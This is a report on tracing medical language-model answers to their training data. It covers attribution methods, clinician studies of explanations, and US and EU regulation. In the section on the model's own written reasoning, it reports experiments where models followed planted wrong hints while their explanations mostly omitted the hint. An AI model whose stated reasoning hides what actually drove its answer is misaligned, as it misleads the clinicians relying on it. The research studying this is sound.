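# Tracing medical language-model answers to training data: what audits in healthcare need, what the methods show, and where they fall short

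## Medical language models, their training data and three kinds of explanation

Training-data attribution tries to estimate which training examples changed a given output of a machine-learning model, and by how much. Developers mostly want it to find mislabelled examples and debug models. In medicine, the hope is that a hospital, developer or regulator could trace bad advice back to the text that produced it, and then address the problem in that text.

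A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. In healthcare, such models mainly answer questions from clinicians, students and patients, and predict what will happen to a patient from the notes in the hospital record. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* introduced NYUTron, an early system for making such predictions, in 2023. NYUTron learned from clinical notes and predicted, among other things, whether a patient would die in hospital or return within 30 days of going home.

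In an invented example of the first job, a doctor asks a model whether a patient who takes warfarin can take ibuprofen for knee pain. The model wrongly replies that a short course is safe. Warfarin slows blood clotting, while ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and impairs the platelets that start a clot. Taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the usual advice is to avoid the combination.

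### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are usually billions of adjustable numbers.

Training sets those numbers. The model receives a piece of real text and predicts each token from the ones before it, and a number called the loss measures how badly it did. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives the standard definition, which for a text of *n* tokens comes to this:

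$$\text{loss} = -\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_n}{n}$$

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the text's first token, *p*₂ is the probability it gave to the second token after reading the first, and so on; ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a training text reads "patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen". If the model gives "avoid" a probability of 0.6, the loss at that token is about 0.5, but if the probability is only 0.05, the loss is about 3.

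The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. If the rate for one parameter is 2, raising that parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by about 0.002, so training lowers the parameter a little. Each training step adjusts all the parameters at once using a small batch of examples, and the next step uses the next batch. The finished model holds only the sum of these changes, with no record of which example moved which parameter, so anyone who wants to know must estimate it afterwards.

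Language models are first pretrained on very large amounts of general text, then fine-tuned on a much smaller amount of task data, such as medical questions. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained the Lang1 family of models on 627 billion tokens from the internet and 80 billion from the records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They then tested models on five hospital tasks, including predicting readmission, death and length of stay. Without fine-tuning, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five, scoring between 36.6% and 71.7%, where guessing would score 50%. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

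The examples for such fine-tuning can come straight from old records. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes turning notes from early in a hospital stay into questions and using later notes to supply the answers. For question answering, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) by Google Research and Google DeepMind describes a less direct method. The developers further trained Gemma 3, a general model, on medical exam questions, partly by having it imitate the responses of a larger "teacher" model. They also had the teacher write about 200,000 new questions. This complicates tracing, because an answer from MedGemma may lead back to a training example that the teacher wrote, and an error in that example originates in the teacher's own training data.

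### MedQA and MIMIC

MedQA is one of two datasets that appear often in this field. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have*, gathered its multiple-choice questions from medical board exams and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions with four options each. Many describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment.

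MIMIC is a series of databases of real patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The current generation, MIMIC-IV, contains laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses, discharge summaries and radiology reports. In *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe how they removed names and other identifiers, shifted the dates, and opened the database to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. Version 3.0, used in *Association of preoperative albumin-corrected anion gap with 28-day mortality in cardiac surgery*, covers about 364,000 patients.

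Scores on MedQA have risen since 2020, when the best system that Jin and colleagues tried answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026 for *From Small to Large*, and the two best reached 94.7%. When the researchers withheld the answer choices on MedQA and two similar sets, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The strongest models could also reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the answer choices alone, which suggests that they had seen those questions in training, although a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memory does not explain the whole score. But the score does not show whether any single correct answer came from medical knowledge, the answer choices or having seen the question before.

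### Three explanations of one wrong answer

The doctor with the warfarin patient might ask why the model answered as it did and mean any of three things.

Input attribution estimates which words of the question drove the answer. The result is often shown as a heatmap. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents a tool with a heatmap of how strongly each input token affected the generated text. SHAP, a common method, scores each word by its average effect on the prediction across different combinations of the other words. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) applied SHAP to a model that uses clinical notes to predict discharge, and flagged words such as "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled."

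For the warfarin question, a heatmap might highlight "knee pain" and "ibuprofen" and leave "warfarin" almost blank. The doctor would learn that the one word that made the question dangerous had little effect on the answer, but not why. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of SHAP and similar methods, which identify the features that mattered most to a prediction but don't show the associations the model has learned.

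A citation is a source that someone, or the system itself, offers in support of the answer. A prescribing guideline that warns against taking the two drugs together would contradict the answer, and the doctor could act on the warning at once. A web page recommending ibuprofen for knee pain in healthy adults would seem to support the answer, but neither document shows where the answer came from.

Training-data attribution looks for that origin. In the invented case, it might find several hundred forum posts from pretraining that recommend ibuprofen for sore knees and never mention other medicines. It might also find a fine-tuning example in which a doctor tells a warfarin patient that paracetamol is safe in ordinary doses. That advice is sound, but it could have made the model more likely to answer "safe" whenever a question mentions both warfarin and a painkiller.

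Finding training text that resembles the question is easier than attribution, and the two are easily confused. The ELIA tool's "Influence Tracing" feature searches the training data of the open model OLMo for the documents most similar to the user's prompt. Those documents may have shaped the answer, but the search does not test whether they did. It could well miss the paracetamol example if enough other texts mention ibuprofen and knees.

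### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Two research communities used the word "attribution" for years with different meanings. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave the two meanings separate names and put them in one framework in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. For both, an evaluator takes a piece of the model's output and a source, and returns a score.

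A corroborative evaluator compares the content of a source and a statement, and returns 1 if the source supports the statement and 0 if it does not. "Supports" can mean that the source contains the same words, that the statement paraphrases it, or that the statement follows logically from it. The source can be any document, whether or not the model trained on it. The comparison does not involve the model, so the same citations would support the same answer about ibuprofen from a different model.

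A contributive evaluator compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on the same data minus the source in question. The score, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the source mattered to this output. Only training data can qualify as a source. Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring the difference. Most existing methods measure the change in loss. Suppose the model gives its reply "yes, that is safe" a probability of 0.9, and would give it 0.7 had it never seen the paracetamol example. Without the example, the loss on that reply rises from about 0.11 to 0.36, so by this measure the example contributed. But the model would still have told the doctor that ibuprofen is safe. Worledge and colleagues propose counting a source only if removing it changes what the answer means. A change from "yes, that is safe" to "yes, he can take it" would not count, but a change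 to "no, avoid it" would. The choice matters a good deal in medicine because a doctor presumably cares about the second measure. The influence functions that dominate current work estimate something close to the first, without training the second model.

A text that supports an answer did not necessarily help cause it, and the reverse is also true. A guideline published last month can support or refute an answer from a model that finished training a year ago, but it cannot have caused that answer. Even a guideline that was in the training data may have made no difference, because the model would have learned the same point from hundreds of other pages. Conversely, the paracetamol example helped cause the answer about ibuprofen but does not support it. Worledge and colleagues warn that attribution methods can flag training texts with no relevant content, and that removing such texts may not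 change the meaning of the output. For debugging, they therefore want contributive scores to find the texts that mattered and a corroborative check to see which of those texts contain the same error.

Their healthcare case study applies this to two tasks. When a model summarises clinical notes, corroboration means checking the summary against the notes. Contributive attribution adds a check on the model, which needs closer monitoring if training texts that a medical expert considers irrelevant turn out to be influential. When a model answers medical questions, clinicians need citations to evidence, which companies such as OpenEvidence and MediSearch supply from reputable research publications. If an answer is wrong, developers and medical experts use contributive attribution to inspect the training texts behind it. The case study is a proposal and includes no experiment on a clinical model.

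The two uses also differ in how complete the list of sources has to be. One good guideline is enough to show the doctor that the ibuprofen answer is wrong, but a developer who finds and deletes one misleading forum post out of several hundred probably won't change the model's answer.

### The model's own written reasoning

The doctor's fourth option is to ask the model. Current models readily write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Asked about the warfarin patient, a model might write that short courses carry little risk and that the patient has no history of ulcers. It generates these sentences as it does any other output, token by token, according to what is probable. Nothing in that process requires them to match the computation that determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) makes this point, and *A rubric landscape for evaluating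 clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that graders must score the faithfulness of a model's clinical reasoning separately, since reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused the answer.

Experiments on MedQA support this, though some more convincingly than others. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, 2026) had six models answer 150 questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 questions on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that about 10% of the reasoning steps affected the answer.

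These figures probably overstate the problem. An exam question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a careful physician would also keep the same answer if one were removed. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer least often on easy questions. They interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, but extra clues would produce the same pattern. They also note that their test measures how sensitive the output is, not what happens inside the model.

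In a second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by introducing a known cause. They added a hint to each question, stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

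*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint, and that searching the text for the hint can be a misleading test of faithfulness. The evidence comes from small models answering general-knowledge questions, so it is hard to say how far it applies to medicine. The objection changes little for doctors, because an explanation that omits the hint still doesn't warn them about it.

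Even perfectly faithful reasoning could show only that the model treated short courses of ibuprofen as low-risk for this patient, not which forum posts or fine-tuning examples created that association, because the model has no record of them to retrieve.

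## What clinicians need from an explanation, and what explanations do to their decisions

The doctor with the warfarin patient might want an explanation to decide whether to trust the answer, to find the error in it, to justify a decision to the patient or a colleague, or to report a fault to the developer. Each use requires different information, and the time available ranges from seconds to days.

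### What each job needs

Clinicians most often cite trust as their reason for wanting an explanation. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons across Canada grade brain tumours with help from an AI model, and asked when they would look at its explanations. Eighteen chose building and calibrating their trust in the model, 16 chose verifying its decisions, and 15 chose cases where they doubted a prediction. To decide how far to trust a model, a doctor mainly needs to know how often it is right about similar questions and how likely this answer is to be wrong, which takes only a line or two to state.

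Reading training examples takes time that clinicians may not have. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports an interview with a doctor who wanted to see training samples similar to the current case to judge how far to trust the model. The same doctor called curiosity about training data a luxury and would hardly have time to look at explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians spent roughly nine minutes on each written case, including all their reading and thinking. Reading a few discharge summaries from the training data could take that long.

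To find an error, the doctor needs something to check against the patient or a reliable source, probably within a minute or so. The neurosurgeons were more likely to want an explanation when the model disagreed with them. One said in an interview that this added work only in cases that might otherwise have ended in a mistake. But a doctor who has forgotten that warfarin and ibuprofen interact will not disagree with a model that also misses the interaction, so has no reason to look. The explanation would have to include the interaction without the doctor asking for it.

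A doctor needs medical reasons to justify a decision, such as the bleeding risk and the guideline that describes it, and can often spend a few minutes finding them. A list of forum posts that influenced the model's answer would not justify the decision. Only one neurosurgeon chose preparing for a discussion with colleagues as a reason to look at an explanation, and none chose writing a report or patient chart. The law may still require reasons that doctors don't ask for.

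Training examples seem most likely to help with fault reports, which can wait hours or days for a response, though the developer would read the examples rather than the doctor. The doctor only has to send the question, the answer and a note of what was wrong, but even that is often hard. Nguyen and colleagues found that machine-learning systems, especially those bought as finished products, often lack a feedback channel, so users complain mainly once faults have piled up. Yet developers told the researchers that they depend on users to report wrong outputs, and two said that they check the data before the model when something fails.

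### What clinicians say they want

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared three types of explanation with 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic health systems. The model predicted whether a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five realistic but synthetic patients, the clinicians saw:

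- an input attribution, which scored how much each measurement had raised or lowered the predicted risk;
- a counterfactual, which showed how the measurements would have to change for the patient to drop out of the high-risk group;
- a rule, such as a list of thresholds for heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen that were enough to keep the prediction high.

The clinicians rated their agreement that an explanation had increased their trust on a scale from −2 to +2. Input attribution scored highest, with an average of 0.54, followed by counterfactuals at 0.37 and rules at 0.30. Thirty of the 39 clinicians preferred to see only the few most important measurements, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule to a complete one. Eighteen wanted more than one type of explanation together.

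These are modest differences in mostly self-reported measures. For the only behavioural measure, clinicians ranked the five measurements that best indicated the patient's risk, and they changed fewer than one position on average after each explanation. All five patients looked high-risk to an expert, so the model's warnings were always plausible. More trust is welcome in such cases but would be harmful if the warning were wrong.

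For *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) surveyed 47 neurosurgeons in twelve countries about a tool that outlines anatomical structures during pituitary surgery. The surgeons preferred displays of how certain the model was about each structure, shown as a percentage or a coloured map. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the model's output, a form of input attribution, did not rank significantly above no explanation. Brown and colleagues did not offer a certainty display, which may be part of the reason input attribution ranked first in their study.

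This research rarely covers training-data attribution. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, five of them in healthcare, and none used it, though most liked the idea once they heard it. One healthcare developer doubted that anyone would learn much from a single example in a large dataset and wanted to see relevant collections of data instead. Ten interviews from 2023 cannot show how common these views are, but the doubt about single examples is reasonable. In the warfarin case, one forum post about sore knees would look harmless, and the developer would see what was missing only by looking at the several hundred posts together.

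### Showing clinicians similar cases

Of the explanations researchers have tested with clinicians, the most similar to training-data attribution is the similar-case explanation, which shows past cases that resemble the current one. Khan and colleagues included a version with two training images and a score for how closely each matched the surgeon's view. It ranked last on average, and no better than showing no explanation. Surgeons found it confusing to see three images at once, and pointed out that small anatomical differences can matter a great deal even when two images look alike overall. Some thought it could help teach junior staff. The displays were mock-ups on a single still image, and the survey did not measure decisions. Surgery also leaves unusually little time for reading, so doctors on a ward might be more receptive.

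A systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, is more favourable. It covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. Results were most consistently positive for example-based explanations, which include similar cases, but the evidence for similar cases themselves is thinner. The largest study in the category showed 118 participants without medical expertise images altered to change the model's prediction, rather than real past cases. In the study closest to the present question, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, an encouraging but small gain.

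Two of the 51 studies showed clinicians the results of influence functions, which estimate how much a training example changed an output. Ud Din and colleagues do not report separately how useful these results were. In one of the two studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often understood them less well than they thought.

Doctors may find influential examples harder to use than similar ones. The paracetamol example from the warfarin case is about a different painkiller and gives sound advice, so a doctor who saw it beside the ibuprofen answer might dismiss it or lose confidence in the tool. Something similar happened in the brain tumour study, where one neurosurgeon saw heatmaps that highlighted areas outside the tumour and then refused to trust the model even where it might be right. The surgeon had no way to tell whether the heatmaps showed a real flaw in the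 model, which would justify the distrust, or were merely noisy, in which case the distrust could lead the surgeon to reject correct output.

### Effects on accuracy

The same study shows that a well-chosen explanation can add little. The neurosurgeons graded 25 brain scans, first alone, then after seeing the model's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap of the image regions the prediction was based on. The model was right on 88% of the scans.

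| Condition | Mean accuracy | Decisions changed from the previous step | Changes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% | – | – |
| With AI prediction | 87.7% | 44 of 759 | 8 (18%) |
| With prediction and heatmap | 88.5% | 13 of 759 | 4 (31%) |

The prediction helped, but adding the heatmap produced no statistically significant further gain. Ud Din and colleagues stress that 31% of the changes prompted by the explanation were wrong, but that figure rests on four decisions, so it is weak evidence that heatmaps mislead. There is stronger evidence that the surgeons rarely changed their minds. They had already committed to a decision twice before seeing the heatmap, which may have made them reluctant to change again.

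Jin, Fatehi and colleagues had compared 16 methods and picked the one that best matched the model's actual decision process, so poor faithfulness is not an obvious cause of the problem. The surgeons complained that the heatmap marked regions without showing what was in them or why they mattered. A bare influence score has the same weakness, because it identifies a training example but not what the model learned from it.

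Across the whole review, trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and clinical decisions improved in 23 of 34. But the second count includes the neurosurgeons, whose rise from 82.5% to 88.5% came almost entirely from the prediction. To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare a prediction shown with the explanation to the same prediction shown alone. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed. In another, 45 emergency physicians used a chest X-ray model with heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses. However, a study of narrowed neck arteries at three centres found a significant improvement in clinical use.

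Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which might address the surgeons' complaint. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis.

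Part of this gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this also removes cases where the advice made the most difference, and that the benefit remained when they separately adjusted for the accuracy of the advice. The experiment supports asking a model to write out its reasoning, but leaves it unclear how much radiologists benefit from reading it. The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, despite the differences in their accuracy.

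Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. In the 2024 trial with nine-minute cases, 50 physicians worked with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a later trial found a modest improvement, and the benefit may be larger when doctors are also trained to use AI. GPT-4 is several generations old, and doctors would lose more by ignoring good advice from a stronger model.

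### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build confidence and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures are better evidence of how the bias works than of how often it would cause harm in a clinic.

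The evidence that explanations help doctors catch such errors is poor. Only six studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested safety, and two of them found a benefit. In a separate experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical detail. Explanations also did not reliably protect clinicians from the errors of deliberately biased models in a 2023 randomised vignette study in *JAMA*.

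Written explanations have not stopped doctors from following wrong advice either. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4% of cases if they saw step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6% if they saw the standard output. Those who saw a list of five diagnoses followed the wrong top suggestion 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors reject bad advice, but this holds only in comparison with the list. Errors in the reasoning also did little to deter the radiologists who saw it. They followed correct diagnoses 91% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 94% when it was faulty.

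The two designs in the review that improved safety both made clinicians compare alternatives. One was the similar-case display tested with 16 clinicians. The other showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and improved both their accuracy and their judgement of when to trust the AI. Training-data attribution could copy the second design, though none of these studies tried it. Influence scores can be positive or negative, so a display could show training examples that pushed the model towards its answer beside examples that pushed it away.

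*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. Showing doctors long training texts could therefore increase over-reliance if they take the mere presence of sources as a sign that someone could check them.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate the danger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial had copied a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot, and their diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests little copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

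### From images to text

Most of this evidence concerns images, and Ud Din and colleagues limit their conclusions to images. Even the GPT-4 experiment with radiologists used scans accompanied by short descriptions. Some results may not apply to a model that answers written questions.

Showing similar cases would probably work less well for text than for images, because a radiologist can compare two scans at a glance, whereas a doctor has to read two clinical notes. Highlighting might work better for text, because a highlighted word has a meaning of its own, while the surgeons had to guess what a highlighted patch of a brain scan meant. Over-reliance seems likely to persist. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident language could make it worse, but found no study that had tested this directly.

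### Requirements that researchers can test

Clinicians' preferences are a reasonable guide to the length and layout of an explanation, but a poor guide to whether it works. A display of influential training examples, or of words within them, should meet these requirements before a hospital relies on it at the bedside:

- **Better decisions.** Clinicians who see the answer with the explanation decide correctly more often than clinicians who see the identical answer alone.
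- **Fewer errors accepted.** On cases where the model is known to be wrong, clinicians follow its advice less often with the explanation than without it, and they don't start rejecting correct advice.
- **Tested understanding.** Clinicians can state what the highlighted example or words have to do with the answer, and researchers score their replies instead of asking whether the explanation felt clear.
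- **Realistic reading time.** The first two results hold under a time limit that matches the clinic, which for a bedside question probably means a minute or less.
- **Useful fault reports.** Developers who receive the influential examples find and correct the cause of a known error more often, or faster, than developers who receive only the question and the wrong answer.

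## What regulators require to be shown about training data and individual outputs

A regulator can require a developer to describe the training data as a whole or to explain a single output. A description might show that a model was trained on the records of adult patients at one New York hospital, which would help another hospital judge whether the model suits its own patients. But a doctor could not learn from it why the model's answer listed ibuprofen as safe for a patient on warfarin. An explanation of that answer might include the patient details the model used, or a guideline that supports the advice.

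No medical AI rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require developers to trace an output to particular training examples. Most existing requirements apply to the training data as a whole. Those that apply to single outputs mostly call for facts about the patient, a medical source or an explanation of how someone reached a decision.

### Which medical software the FDA oversees

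The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In December 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The agency explains how it interprets this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but developers can use it to see which products the agency intends to oversee.

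Software falls outside the definition of a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, guidelines and published studies.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so to avoid relying primarily on the software.

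A tool built to answer doctors' prescribing questions would probably meet the first two criteria. Whether it meets Criterion 3 is less clear, because "a short course is safe" is one specific answer rather than a list of options. FDA treats a specific treatment output as failing Criterion 3, but does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It also lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that meet Criterion 3. The tool could probably avoid device oversight if it met Criterion 4. The same tool built for patients would be a device, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

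Whether a language model is regulated as a medical device depends largely on its maker's stated purpose. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use usually falls outside device law, even if doctors consult it every day.

The guidance does not settle whether Criterion 2 applies to training data. In one of FDA's examples, software counts as a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that no one can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". Forum posts would probably not qualify. But FDA describes Criterion 2 as covering the types of data a product takes as input, which suggests the patient's details and any documents the model consults, not the text it learned from. If the criterion also covered training data, a developer would have to show which sources an answer depended on, and attribution would be one of the few ways to try.

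### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

Criterion 4 is the American provision most relevant to explaining an output. FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the product's purpose and users, listing the medical information it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should include the results of clinical studies and enough detail about the data for professionals to judge whether it represents their own patients by disease, sex, ethnicity and place of collection. These recommendations concern the product and its data as a whole.

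FDA also recommends that, for each output, the software show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected in the input. Ideally, the software should also show how its logic applied to that patient, for example by matching the patient's details to the criteria in a guideline. The agency expects adequate background on the underlying sources even if the software is complex or proprietary.

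Three of FDA's examples show what this could look like:

- Software that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies should identify the studies that most closely match the patient. It should also supply the full reports and summarise the strength of each study, including the number of patients and whether the researchers randomised them.
- Software for chronic lung disease that tracks how far a patient walks should compare the patient with people in its database of similar age and disease severity.
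- Software that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, current source, such as the official drug labels on the DailyMed website.

In the cancer example, listing the studies amounts to tracing the output to its data, because the software searches the studies each time and bases its ranking on what it finds. There is no such list for a language model trained on the same studies. Its developer can add a search for relevant documents, but the results may be citations only in the corroborative sense that Worledge and colleagues describe.

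FDA has not stated whether such citations would be enough. At a March 2026 industry briefing, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said in response to a question that large language models may meet Criterion 4 if they sufficiently enable a professional to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency has no specific advice on what kind of user testing would demonstrate this, though it may ask for test results if it has doubts. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the January guidance does not address AI.

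Good citations probably serve the criterion's purpose better than attribution would, because a doctor can see from a guideline that the ibuprofen answer is wrong. FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the facts that matter most to the decision first. A long list of training texts would add to the overload.

Software for urgent decisions is subject to device oversight, however well it explains its output. FDA considers that such software fails Criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. It cites automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. A tool that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is therefore a device, although Deoras added that not every 24-hour prediction fails the test. Before January, FDA applied this test under Criterion 3. Covington notes that FDA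 has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled software that counts as a device. It recommends that developers applying to sell such software describe where the training and test data came from, how they collected and labelled the data, and how well it represents the intended patients. They should also show that they kept the test data separate from the training data. The draft suggests giving users a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. All of this documents the dataset or the product.

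### The American label for predictive tools

Hospitals have also received information about training data through the rules for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, the HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to make 31 "source attributes" available to users.

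The attributes include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended patients, its known risks, and how the developer tested and will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to read the information in plain language, on screen or through a link. The attributes describe the tool, so the same label would apply to two patients with opposite predictions. HTI-1 also requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

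ONC has decided to abolish both duties. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and all the requirements for AI model cards, its term for the source attributes. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still removes the model card requirements. According to the US Government Accountability Office's review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. Both duties therefore formally remain in force in early December 2026.

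Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the agency considers the safety of algorithms a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The Department of Health and Human Services expects the whole of HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, a figure also given in Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

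The first reason is plausible for clinicians, who have little time to read explanations, but the label has other readers. A large majority of public comments on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some argued that it mainly served the hospital teams that buy tools, govern their use and check their safety. In a letter to the agency, the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. Such a label can be worth having even if few people read it at the moment of use.

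From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same information will have to negotiate for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requesting them again with every model update. The essay also points out that many decision-support tools fall outside FDA's device review, so the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal minimum for them. Under that rule, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but developers do not have to disclose a model's training data.

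### Medical devices and listed uses under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical AI system can be high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, or because Annex III of the Act lists its use. The listed healthcare uses include triage of emergency patients, dispatch of ambulances and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for healthcare services.

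EU device law requires an outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that only a narrow category of devices may avoid being classed as high-risk, such as certain low-risk products that their makers can self-certify. A tool sold to answer prescribing questions would probably be high-risk as a device, but answering such questions is not a listed use, which affects what a patient can demand.

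These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). High-risk duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, the same date as in the earlier provisional deal (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*). For AI in medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 (MedTech Europe, *AI Digital Health Newsletter*).

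Device industry associations wanted a larger change, arguing that manufacturers should meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The European Parliament proposed moving the device laws to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The final deal left them in Section A, so manufacturers must comply with both sets of rules. But the European Commission had proposed the same move in December 2025, in a separate revision of the device laws. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent after this move. If legislators adopt that part of the revision, most of the high-risk duties below will no longer apply directly to devices.

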